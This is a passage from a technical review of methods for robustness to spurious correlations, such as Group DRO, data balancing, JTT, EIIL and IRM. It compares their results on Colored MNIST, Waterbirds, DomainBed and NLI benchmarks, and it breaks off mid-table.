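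### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the average loss in whichever group is worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the objective as

$$\min_f \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \hat{P}_g}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right]$$

where P̂_g is the training data in group g. Their algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and repeats three steps:

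1. Draw an example from a group g and compute its loss.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Update the model with the gradient of that loss, multiplied by q_g.

Groups with high losses gain weight, so the model spends more of its training on them.

Worst-case training over environments fails on Colored MNIST because colour is at least 80% reliable in any mixture of the two training environments. But within a group, colour either always matches the label or never does, so some mixture of groups makes colour uninformative. In the two-bit model, the rule "0.7 × colour" has a loss of 0.045 in the groups where colour matches the label and 1.445 in the others. The digit rule has a loss of 0.375 in all four groups, which is the lowest possible worst-group loss.

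This argument fails when a network memorises its training set, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and Group DRO has nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues observed this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the smallest group was blond men. With standard settings, ERM and Group DRO both classified nearly every training image correctly in every group, and both scored 41.1% on the worst group at test. On Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, Group DRO scored 76.9% on the worst group and ERM 60.0%, though both averaged about 97%.

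Stronger regularisation fixed much of this. When the penalty on large weights was 1,000 times its usual strength, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 86.7%, while ERM's fell to 37.8%. A strongly regularised model cannot fit every training example, and ERM keeps the average loss low by making errors in small groups. Stopping training early had a similar effect. Because small groups overfit more, Sagawa and colleagues also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by about three percentage points.

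### Balancing the groups

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tests two simpler uses of the same labels. Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the examples but draws from each group equally often. On Colored MNIST, either change would make colour match the label half the time, while the digit would still match it 75% of the time, so ERM on the balanced data should learn the digit. The paper also tests balancing only the classes, which needs no group labels but would do nothing on Colored MNIST because its classes are already about equal in size.

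They trained each method with 50 random settings on four datasets. Average worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for ERM, 78.4% for reweighting, 78.8% for subsampling and 80.5% for Group DRO. Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0%, compared with 69.6% for reweighting and 68.9% for subsampling. The task in MultiNLI is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words are the spurious feature. Over the other three datasets, subsampling averaged 82.2% and Group DRO 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI, where only about 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word.

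There is also a theoretical reason why fixed weights may not be enough. For least squares, worst-case training is equivalent to training with some fixed weighting of the data, but this need not hold for a neural network. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and a non-convex loss, in which the larger of the two losses is 0.6 under group DRO and 1.0 under every fixed weighting.

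Reweighting also depends more on regularisation than subsampling does. When a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression trained for long enough reaches the same boundary whatever positive weights the examples have, but removing examples can move that boundary. Idrissi and colleagues found a similar pattern in deep networks. Without early stopping or strong weight decay, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting and 10.3 for Group DRO, but only 1.5 for subsampling. Reweighting with early stopping partly resembles subsampling. On CelebA, the best reweighted model had seen only about 44% of the majority examples when training stopped.

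### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed a method that needs group labels for only a small part of the data. It has three steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on all the training data.
2. Freeze the representation and discard the final linear layer.
3. Fit a new linear layer on held-out data in which the groups are equally common.

Park and colleagues list worst-group scores for this method of 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, compared with 69.1% and 62.6% for ERM. The last layer only computes weighted sums of the features, so new weights cannot add information that the features lack. The ERM network must therefore have already computed features that identify the bird or the hair colour, and its errors came largely from how the last layer weighted them. This fits the earlier finding that freezing a good representation and training only the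 classifier works as well as a carefully timed warm-up.

Park and colleagues also report cases where ERM's features are less adequate. On MultiNLI, last-layer retraining scored 68.5%, little better than ERM's 66.8% and well below Group DRO's 76.0%. On Colored MNIST with colour 80% reliable, it scored 67.3%, compared with 30.9% for ERM and 73.1% for Group DRO. If the two debiased models ignore colour, these scores mean that they put about 85% and 96% of the digits in the correct half. ERM's features thus contained most, but not all, of the information about the digit. Some of that information may have come from pretraining on ordinary photographs.

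### Worst-group accuracy on Colored MNIST

Park and colleagues tested several methods on 30,000 training images with the usual label noise, varying how often colour matched the label. Their own method, SCER, adds two terms to Group DRO. It computes the average features of each group and then two directions: Δ_spur, the average difference between colours within a class, and Δ_core, the average difference between classes within a colour. If β is the weight vector of the final classifier, the training loss is

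$$\text{Group DRO loss} \;+\; \lambda_{spur} \frac{\beta^\top \Delta_{spur}}{\|\beta\|_\Sigma} \;-\; \lambda_{core} \frac{\beta^\top \Delta_{core}}{\|\beta\|_\Sigma}$$

with each ratio averaged over the classes. The denominator is the standard deviation of the classifier's score. The first ratio is therefore the number of standard deviations by which the score changes, on average, when the colour changes and the class does not. The second is the same for a change of class. Park and colleagues derive these terms from a formula for worst-group error that assumes normally distributed features and an almost perfect spurious correlation.

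| Colour matches label | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images in smallest group | 3,002 | 1,469 | 731 | 138 |
| ERM | 30.9% | 7.8% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Resampling | 72.2% | 70.8% | 70.7% | 45.4% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 72.7% | 70.7% | 38.7% |
| SCER | 73.6% | 73.0% | 72.8% | 56.0% |

When colour matches the label in up to 95% of training images, all three debiasing methods come within five points of the 75% ceiling, and SCER improves on Group DRO by at most 2.1 points. At 99%, all three fall sharply. The methods can learn what the digit adds to colour only by comparing same-coloured images with different labels, and at 99% each colour has only about 150 images with the rarer label. A quarter of those have a digit that does not match the label. The resampling must have balanced the groups, since balancing the classes would have changed nothing. It therefore repeats the rarer-label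 images over a hundred times as often as the common ones, which makes them easy to memorise.

Balancing cannot work if a group is missing. Park and colleagues removed one group, so that every image of one colour had the same label. Resampling scored 16.3% on the worst group, Group DRO 44.1% and SCER 59.6%. SCER may do better because one class still contains both colours, so it can estimate the direction of colour from that class and discourage the classifier from using that direction on the other.

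IRM scored 25.0% on the worst group at 80%, lower than ERM. This is probably weak evidence about how IRM performs with suitable environments. Park and colleagues define domains by the spurious feature, so IRM appears to have used the two colours as its environments. The relationship between digit and label is not invariant across those environments. A digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 with probability 92% if it is red and 43% if it is green. Group labels are therefore a poor substitute for environment labels if a method treats each value of the spurious feature as an environment.

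### Generating the missing backgrounds

If we know what the spurious feature is, we can also change it in the images. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) do this for backgrounds in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*. They cut out the object with a segmentation model and use an image generator to paint four new backgrounds around it. They then pretrain a network to give the same object similar features on different backgrounds, and finish with two epochs of group-balanced ERM followed by Group DRO.

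Their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, compared with 92.3% for last-layer retraining and 91.6% for ordinary Group DRO. These differences are within the variation between runs. The gain was much larger on MetaShift, another image benchmark with misleading contexts, where the method scored 81.7%, compared with 72.8% and 67.1%. Without the pretraining step, the Waterbirds score fell to 89.6%, so the new images alone do not account for the result. On Colored MNIST, the equivalent would be recolouring every digit at random, which would remove the problem. The approach is most useful when someone can name the misleading feature and a generator can change it without changing the object.

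### Learning from a first model's mistakes

Two well-known methods train without group labels by using one model's errors to guide another. Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, works as follows:

1. Train a model with ERM for a small number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model on the full data with each of these examples repeated λ_up times.

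Learning from Failure (LfF), from Nam and colleagues, trains both models at the same time. The biased model uses a loss that emphasises examples it already finds easy, which strengthens its reliance on whatever it learned first. The other model weights each example by

$$W(x) = \frac{\ell(f_B(x), y)}{\ell(f_B(x), y) + \ell(f_D(x), y)}$$

where f_B is the biased model and f_D the one we want to debias. An example gets a weight near 1 if f_B does badly on it and f_D does well.

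Both methods assume that a network learns the spurious feature first, so the examples it gets wrong early in training are those where that feature predicts the wrong label. This is plausible for the ten-colour versions of the task, where colour is easy to learn and the labels have no added noise. It is less plausible with the usual 25% label noise.

One problem is overcorrection. Suppose colour matches the label 80% of the time and the first model follows colour exactly. Its errors are then the images with the "wrong" colour, and repeating them λ_up times changes how often colour matches the label to

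$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2\,\lambda_{up}}$$

The digit still matches the label 75% of the time. At λ_up = 4, colour is uninformative, as it would be after balancing the groups. Above 12, colour matches the label less than 25% of the time, so predicting the opposite of what colour suggests is more accurate than using the digit. This could not happen with clean labels, because the digit would always match the label.

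LfF seems to have overcorrected in Park and colleagues' test. At 80% it had an average accuracy of 74.0% but 4.1% on the worst group. A model that always predicted the opposite of the class that colour suggests would score 90% on average, because the test set reverses the colours, and 0% on the worst group. LfF's weighting formula can produce this outcome. If f_B gives 99% probability to the class that colour suggests and f_D still gives each class 50%, an image with a misleading colour gets about 60 times the weight of one with a matching colour. The ratio increases further once f_D starts to predict the opposite of what colour suggests. JTT avoided this and scored 65.2% on the worst group.

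The other problem arises when the first model learns the digit. Its errors are then the images with flipped labels, and including each one three times reduces the digit's reliability from 75% to 50%. If colour is 70% reliable, any λ_up above about 1.3 makes colour the stronger cue in the new training set, which pushes the second model towards the spurious feature.

Pal and colleagues report results consistent with this. The table gives accuracy on images with reversed colours. Their own method, SITAR, also trains without group labels.

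| Colour matches label in training | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.8% | 66.7% | 27.3% | 0% |
| JTT | 56.3% | 53.6% | 61.2% | 0% |
| LfF | 58.5% | 64.3% | 69.6% | 0% |
| SITAR | 69.9% | 70.2% | 71.5% | 70.3% |

JTT and LfF help only when colour is the stronger cue. At 50% there is no bias to remove, and JTT scores 17.5 points below ERM. Pal and colleagues nevertheless describe it as competitive there. At 100%, no image has a misleading colour, so neither method has useful errors to learn from. LfF does well at 90%, scoring 69.1% with the colours as in training and 69.6% with them reversed, so overcorrection evidently depends on the details of training.

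The claim that these methods need no group labels also applies only to training. Idrissi and colleagues chose every method's settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, and JTT averaged 74.1% over their four datasets. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT's average fell by 19.7 points and ERM's by 15.6, which put JTT below ERM. Park and colleagues also used group labels to choose the checkpoint for every method.

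### Inferring environments

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) proposed environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which uses a first model to construct environments for IRM. After training a model f with ERM, it divides the examples to make the IRMv1 penalty of that model as large as possible:

$$\max_{q} \; \sum_e \left\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(e)\, \ell\left(w \cdot f(x_i), y_i\right) \right\|^2$$

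Here q_i(e) is the share of example i assigned to environment e. IRM or another method then trains a new model on the resulting environments.

In the two-bit model, with half the squared error as the loss, each example contributes f(f − Y) to the gradient. Since the ERM model's outputs lie between −1 and 1, this contribution is negative when the model classifies the example correctly and positive when it does not. With two environments, the penalty is largest when one contains all the correctly classified examples and the other contains all the misclassified ones. EIIL therefore starts from the same information as JTT, namely which examples the ERM model misclassifies.

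If the first model follows colour, colour matches the label for every image in one inferred environment and for none in the other, while the digit matches it 75% of the time in both. These environments are far more useful than the original pair, raising the penalty for "0.7 × colour" from 0.0098 to 1.46. IRM hardly needs the penalty here, because weighting the environments equally already makes colour uninformative. If the first model follows the digit instead, the digit matches the label for every image in one environment and for none in the other, colour matches it equally often in both, and IRM learns colour.

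Park and colleagues tested EIIL on the two-environment version of Colored MNIST, where colour is the stronger cue. The inferred environments matched the true ones for more than 95% of images. With these environments, test accuracy was 58.5% for IRM, 68.2% for Group DRO and 72.6% for SCER. When they reduced the match to about 70%, the scores fell to 53.7%, 54.6% and 65.1%. Group DRO and SCER lost more accuracy than IRM, but SCER still scored highest.

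### What pooled data cannot settle

In the ZIN paper (2022), Lin, Zhu and colleagues proved that learning invariant features from pooled data is impossible in general without further information. A better algorithm for inferring environments would therefore still need an assumption about which feature is spurious.

In an imagined second version of Colored MNIST, colour matches the label 85% of the time in both training environments, while the digit matches it 70% of the time in one and 80% in the other. If we pool equal amounts of data from the two training environments in each version, every combination of digit, colour and label is equally common in both versions. The invariant feature is the digit in the original and colour in the imagined version, so no method that sees only the pooled data can identify it in both.

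JTT, LfF and EIIL assume that the feature a network learns first is the unwanted one. ZIN instead uses additional variables recorded with each example, such as its time or location, to learn how to divide the data into environments, so the user does not have to supply them. For this to work, the relation between the spurious feature and the label must vary with those variables, and the relation we want to keep must stay the same.

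SITAR also relies on an assumption of this kind. It compresses each image into a small set of numbers with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from those numbers. It then measures how strongly each number correlates with the label and adds noise in proportion to that correlation. The classifier has to predict the label despite the noise and give nearly the same output with and without it. On Colored MNIST, one number correlated with the label at about 0.72, and changing it altered the digit's colour while mostly preserving its shape.

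This is how SITAR can reach 70.3% when colour and label always agree in training. Nothing in those data shows that colour is the wrong cue, so the method would discard colour even if it were the feature we wanted. It also needs an autoencoder that isolates the spurious feature. When Pal and colleagues weakened the part of the loss that encourages this separation, accuracy with reversed colours fell to about 10%. On Waterbirds, SITAR scored only 31.0% on the worst group when it used raw pixels and had no training images with misleading backgrounds.

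| Method | Information needed | What it changes | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Group labels for the training data | Weight of each group, updated during training | Memorises small groups unless strongly regularised |
| Subsampling | Group labels for the training data | Which examples remain | Leaves little data if one group is tiny |
| Reweighting | Group labels for the training data | How often each group appears | Loses its effect in long training without regularisation |
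| Last-layer retraining | Group labels for a balanced held-out set | The final linear layer | Cannot recover features that ERM did not learn |
| SCER | Group labels for the training data | Group weights and the classifier's use of group differences | Worst-group accuracy falls to 56% at a 99% correlation |
| Generated backgrounds | Group labels, and knowledge that the background misleads | The images, pretraining and group weights | Depends on the quality and variety of the generated images |
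| JTT and LfF | Class labels, plus group labels to choose settings | Weight of examples that a biased model gets wrong | Harmful if that model learns the wanted feature; can overcorrect when labels are noisy |
| EIIL | Class labels and a biased first model | The division into environments | Selects the spurious feature if the first model uses the wanted one |
| ZIN | Additional variables such as time or place | The division into environments | Fails if the spurious relation does not vary with those variables |
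| SITAR | Class labels | Noise on features that correlate with the label | Needs the spurious feature to be separable and the most strongly correlated |

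## Results on benchmarks and the choice of hyperparameters

The fifth premise in the argument for IRM is that training works with settings chosen without test data. IRMv1 has many settings, including the penalty weight λ, the length of the warm-up, the learning rate and the stopping point. In ordinary supervised learning, people choose such settings by accuracy on validation data held out from the same source as the training data, but on Colored MNIST this procedure selects the wrong model.

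### Why validation accuracy favours colour

A model that relies on colour is more accurate on data from the training environments than one that relies on digit shape. Choosing hyperparameters by validation accuracy on that data therefore selects the colour model whenever the search produces both. A search over λ usually produces models close to both, because small values of λ give nearly the ERM solution, so validation tends to select the IRM runs in which the penalty had the least effect.

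*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports a similar problem within training runs, where checkpoints with high validation accuracy did poorly on the test set. It suggests this is a major reason many methods score lower once researchers stop tuning them on test data.

The original IRM hyperparameter search avoided this problem by using the test environment. As Kamath and colleagues noted, it kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across all three environments. By that measure, the digit rule scores 75% and the colour rule 10%. A model that uses colour in reverse also scores 10%, because it would be 90% accurate at test but only 10% accurate in one of the training environments. The published test accuracy of 66.9% therefore shows that IRMv1 works with some settings, but not that someone without test labels could have found them.

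### Three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, because any such rule makes an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. They compare three rules:

1. **Training-environment validation.** Set aside part of each training environment, pool these parts, and keep the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
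2. **Leaving one environment out.** For each setting, train one model per training environment, leaving that environment out, and measure the model's accuracy on it. Pick the setting with the best average and retrain on all the training environments. This assumes that the training and test environments come from a common distribution over environments.
3. **Test-environment validation.** Keep the model with the highest accuracy on data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark methods, but it indicates what a method can do with good settings. They allow one evaluation per setting, at the end of training, so nobody can use test data to decide when to stop.

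The published version of their test suite, DomainBed, applies these rules to 14 methods on seven image datasets, using each environment in turn as the test set. For every method and test environment, it tries 20 random hyperparameter settings, and it repeats the whole search three times. This required training 58,000 models. ERM gets as much tuning as the other methods. The five datasets not based on MNIST all use the same ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, and the same random changes to the training images.

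### Colored MNIST under each rule

The table gives Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's accuracy results on Colored MNIST, averaged over the three choices of test environment. DomainBed applies Group DRO to environments, so Group DRO here means the worst-case training over environments described earlier.

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | V-REx | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 51.5% | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.1% |
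| Leaving one environment out | 36.7% | 40.3% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| Test-environment validation | 57.8% | 67.7% | 67.0% | 61.1% |

With training-environment validation, IRM has no real advantage over ERM. The average score is about 52%, but each of the four methods scores 72–73% when the reversed environment is part of the training data and only 10.0–10.2% when it is the test environment, as in the original task.

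Leaving one environment out gives the lowest scores, although it looks better suited to the problem because it tests each setting on an unfamiliar environment. When the reversed environment is the final test, a colour-following model trained on either remaining environment scores 80% or 90% on the other, so this method again favours colour. In the other two cases, one of the two training environments has reversed colours, so a model trained on either one learns a colour rule that is only 10–20% accurate on the other. A network that learns nothing scores 50%, so the method selects settings with which training fails. If the final model then guesses in these two cases and follows colour when tested on the reversed environment, its average accuracy is (50 + 50 + 10)/3 = 36.7%, which is exactly ERM's score.

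Choosing hyperparameters by holding out one training environment also puts IRM at a disadvantage on this dataset. There are only two training environments, so holding one out leaves the penalty with nothing to compare. This would matter much less with many training environments.

The methods differ clearly only when hyperparameters are chosen by validation on the test environment. The first version of the DomainBed paper, from July 2020, gives the scores for each environment but omits V-REx. The scores on the reversed environment were as follows.

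| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Leaving one environment out | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Test-environment validation | 30.0% | 65.2% | 37.4% |

IRM's 65.2% is close to the original 66.9%. In each search, the first and third rules were applied to the same 20 trained networks. The search had therefore produced networks that mostly used the digit, but training-environment validation did not select them. So this part of the fifth premise fails on the task that Arjovsky and colleagues designed to demonstrate IRM.

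Selecting hyperparameters on test data also raised ERM's score by 20 points. When both methods were tuned this way, IRM led by about 35 points. Its lead was 50 points in the original experiments, where ERM had not gone through the same search. The smaller figure is a better estimate of how much IRM's penalty contributes.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention other proposals for choosing settings, such as using a separate dataset, which works only if the two datasets are sufficiently alike, or using the training objective with its penalty included. The training objective cannot be used directly to choose λ for IRMv1, because the penalty is never negative. Raising λ therefore never lowers the objective's minimum, and λ = 0 always does at least as well as any other value.

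One could instead score every trained model with the same large penalty weight, on held-out data from the training environments. In the two-bit model with a weight of 1,000, the digit rule scores lowest at 0.75, compared with 1 for the zero predictor and about 4 for ERM's solution. Using held-out data also avoids the problem that the penalty vanishes on memorised examples. But this method still requires choosing a scoring weight, and a weight below about 87 would favour ERM's solution.

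### A 2026 result without test-environment validation

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, report 76.0% accuracy on the reversed environment using training-environment validation. They ran only their own method, causal robust optimisation (CRO), and copied the scores for ERM, IRM, V-REx and the others from DomainBed, so their table provides new evidence only about CRO.

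CRO assumes that a hidden variable U influences both the image and the label. The probability of a label in environment e is then

$$P^e(y \mid x) = \sum_u P^e(u \mid x) \, P(y \mid x, u)$$

The first factor, which infers the hidden variable from the image, may change between environments. The second, which predicts the label from both, must stay the same. After ordinary training, CRO repeats two steps:

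1. Change the first factor to construct a plausible new environment in which the current classifier does as badly as possible.
2. Refit the final layer to lower its worst loss over all the environments constructed so far.

On Colored MNIST, the constructed environments can include some where the correlation between colour and label is the reverse of that in both training environments. When the test environment had this reversed correlation, the procedure almost always stopped after three to six rounds.

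CRO's success does not show that training-environment validation is a good selection rule here. A candidate model that relied on colour would have had a validation accuracy of about 85%, and the rule would have chosen it. CRO's search apparently produced no such model, whereas IRM's search includes penalties so weak that IRM behaves like ERM. The comparison therefore depends partly on which settings each search covers. Restricting IRM's search to large values of λ could give it the same advantage, but validation accuracy does not show which values are large enough.

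Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also tested how CRO depends on the number of values assumed for U. Test error in the reversed environment stayed near 23% up to 113 values and rose to about 90% at 128, the size of the representation. They used small to moderate numbers for their main results. They state that they never used target labels to select a model, but the results in the test environment showed which numbers were safe. The safe range is wide, so this probably made little difference.

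The score of 76.0% is slightly above the 75% ceiling for a model that ignores colour. Many of CRO's checkpoints had error rates of roughly 35–42% in the training environments but 22–30% at test. Like some versions of Fishr, these checkpoints must have used colour in reverse. The selected model may have done so too, in which case a test at β = 0.9 makes it look better than it is.

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) estimates each classifier's worst-case error when the assignment of colours can change. The error was about 95% for ERM, 90% for worst-case training, 65% for IRM, and 25% for both CRO and a classifier trained on greyscale images. IRM closed less than half the gap between ERM and the greyscale classifier.

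CRO loses its large lead on PACS, another DomainBed dataset. PACS contains seven classes of object in four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), and each style serves in turn as the test environment. CRO's average accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 85.5% for ERM and 83.5% for IRM.

### DomainBed's other datasets and later comparisons

The next table averages Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's scores over the six DomainBed datasets other than Colored MNIST.

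| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | V-REx | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 69.1% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 66.9% |
| Leaving one environment out | 67.6% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 67.0% |
| Test-environment validation | 70.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 69.1% |

IRM trails ERM under every selection rule, including the one that uses test data, so poorly chosen hyperparameters cannot fully explain the gap. Most of the gap under the first rule comes from DomainNet, where IRM scored 33.9% and ERM 40.9%. Without DomainNet, the averages are 74.3% for IRM and 74.7% for ERM. With test-environment validation, IRM still trails by about 1.8 points on the remaining five datasets.

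Terra Incognita, which comes from the camera-trap photographs of Beery and colleagues, is the closest of the six to the problem of animals and backgrounds. With training-environment validation, IRM scored 47.6% and ERM 46.1%, but the standard error of ERM's score was 1.8 points. With test-environment validation, ERM scored higher, at 53.0% compared with 50.5% for IRM.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ERM's average over all seven datasets by more than one point and that no improvement is statistically significant. Their table contains one exception to the first claim, since CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points when hyperparameters are chosen by leaving one environment out. They also warn that this negative result holds only for the conditions they tested.

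The size of the pretrained network mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 raised ERM's average accuracy by 3.7 points on the five datasets not based on MNIST. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that an ImageNet-pretrained network's accuracy in new environments depends mainly on its accuracy on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 is small by current standards, so these scores are weak evidence of how much IRM would improve a much larger pretrained model.

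In a more recent comparison, *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) also found ERM and IRM almost equal. It froze the main part of the network so that differences between methods would come from the training objective.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| VLCS | 74.3% | 74.5% |
| OfficeHome | 56.5% | 56.1% |

ERM's score on PACS is 23 points below its score in DomainBed, where the whole network was trained. The networks may have differed in other ways, but this gap is far larger than any between ERM and IRM. The paper reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points for its own method.

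Results on WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts that Koh and colleagues released in 2021, are also mixed. Zhou and colleagues cite WILDS and DomainBed as evidence that invariant methods help only sometimes. On Camelyon17, one of the WILDS datasets, IRMv1's small lead over ERM disappeared once both used rich features.

Some methods fail to beat ERM because the invariance they learn does not extend to new environments. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) finds that many algorithms learn representations that are invariant across the training environments but not in unseen ones. It also finds a second pattern, in which invariance increases everywhere but the representation of the unseen environment gets worse and limits accuracy. The first pattern is evidence against the third premise, that what is invariant across the training environments is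 invariant elsewhere.

### Whether the benchmarks contain the right kind of shift

There is good theoretical reason to expect ERM and IRM to tie on most of these datasets. In the first version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that, outside Colored MNIST, changing the environment alters the images but probably not the true relation between image and label. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* reports that ERM and IRM converge to the same solution under that kind of shift.

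*Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) also notes that the features distinguishing the environments in VLCS and the Office datasets, such as image style, do not correlate with the classes. In PACS, for example, every style includes all seven classes, so knowing that an image is a sketch does not help a model guess what it shows. A model that relies on sketch-like texture may still fail on photographs, but it is not using style as a shortcut to the label, as models do with colour on Colored MNIST.

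*Spawrious* extends this criticism to other benchmarks. In the WILDS dataset of satellite images, the mix of labels differs between African and other regions, but the test images differ from the training images mainly by being several years newer, and they do not reverse a correlation that held in training. Waterbirds and CelebA contain misleading correlations but have no unseen test environments. They also have no standard division into training environments, so an IRM score on either depends on how the experimenter divides the data. *Spawrious* introduces its own benchmark to combine misleading backgrounds with unseen test environments. It considers Colored MNIST, which has both features, too simple to represent real backgrounds.

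*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a benchmark can reliably detect reliance on spurious correlations. It proves that such a benchmark should not show strong "accuracy on the line", a pattern in which models with higher accuracy on data like the training data also have higher accuracy in new environments. Most of the leading benchmarks do show it. In a related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the condition is that the non-causal correlation reverses at test or becomes sufficiently less informative.

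Colored MNIST illustrates why a change in the spurious correlation is not enough. Suppose colour matches the label with probability c at test, and let q again be the share of conflicts in which a perfect digit reader follows the digit. The model's expected accuracy is

$$c + q\,(0.75 - c)$$

In training, where c averages 0.85, relying more on the digit always lowers accuracy. At test time, this reliance raises accuracy only if c is below 0.75.

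| Colour's reliability at test | Colour model | Digit model | As reliance on colour grows, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 75% | Rises, as in training |
| 78% | 78% | 75% | Rises, as in training |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | Falls |
| 10% | 10% | 75% | Falls |

In the second row, colour is less reliable than in training but still a better cue than the digit. On a benchmark with this shift, ERM would score higher than a perfect invariant model, and training and test accuracy would rise together. ERM's lead would be real for that test environment, but it would not show what happens when colour becomes less reliable than the digit.

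The diagnosis is informative only if the models differ enough in how much they use the spurious feature, because they also differ in general ability. If every model ignored colour, those that recognised digits better would score higher in both the training and test environments. Training and test accuracy would then be positively correlated ("accuracy on the line") even though the relation between colour and label had reversed.

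If Salaudeen and colleagues are right, ERM's strong average in DomainBed is weak evidence against methods like IRM, because most of the datasets hardly penalise the error that IRM is meant to prevent. But their argument is not evidence that IRM works, since IRM fails even on Colored MNIST, which has the kind of shift it was designed for, unless its hyperparameters are chosen using test data. The DomainBed results remain useful for data that shift as PACS or VLCS does, where ERM is a reasonable default.

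Average accuracy can also hide a relevant shift when it affects only some of the test images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used a gradient-based search called OODSelect to find subsets of widely used benchmarks in which models with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on the new data. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the test images.

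On Colored MNIST, a model can have the higher overall accuracy and still fail on a subset of the images. If nine-tenths of the test images are coloured as in training and one-tenth have reversed colours, the colour model scores 77.5% overall and the digit model 75%. On the reversed tenth, the colour model scores 10% and the digit model 75%. A search for such subsets could also find chance patterns, especially if the subsets are tested on the same models used to find them. The images in each subset that OODSelect found were related in meaning, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

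Benchmarks with a strong reversal leave more room for improvement, but many methods still do poorly on them. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to medical data. Methods designed to generalise to new environments clearly beat ERM only when the correlation was extreme and ERM scored worse than chance on the reversed test environment. Even then, these methods performed far worse than a model trained on data without the added correlation.

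*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compares methods that also use unlabelled images from the test environment on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST. It reports that most of them generalised poorly when such images were scarce, and some did worse than ERM. The paper's own method, which minimises the worst-case loss over a set of plausible test distributions, beat ERM by 38.9 percentage points on Waterbirds, 49.5 on CelebA and 6.6 on Colored MNIST. Gains as large as those on Waterbirds and CelebA are impossible on PACS or VLCS, where ERM already scores about 86% and 78%. All three gains also depend on unlabelled test images, which neither IRM nor the other methods in DomainBed's main comparison receive during training.

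## Invariance training for text classifiers and reward models

Text also contains misleading cues, such as the negation words in MultiNLI. That dataset tests natural language inference (NLI), in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Cues in the hypothesis let a model guess many labels without reading the premise. Researchers have tried IRM on this and other text tasks, and have used related methods in training chatbots, where a reward model that scores answers can learn to favour cues such as length.

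### Language inference with known biases

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tested IRMv1 on three versions of NLI, each closer to real data than the last, in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*. In the simplest version, each sentence is a single letter, and the premise entails the hypothesis if the letters match. They flipped 25% of the training labels and appended a second letter that matched the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, as colour does in Colored MNIST. On test data with clean labels, where the appended letter never matched the label, ERM scored 0% and IRM scored 100%.

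The next version fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained text network, on real sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset. A marker placed before each hypothesis matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. The table gives accuracy on test sets where the marker matched the label 80%, 33% and 0% of the time.

| Training | 80% | 33% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.5% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
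| IRM | 92.3% | 87.2% | 83.5% |
| ERM without markers | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |

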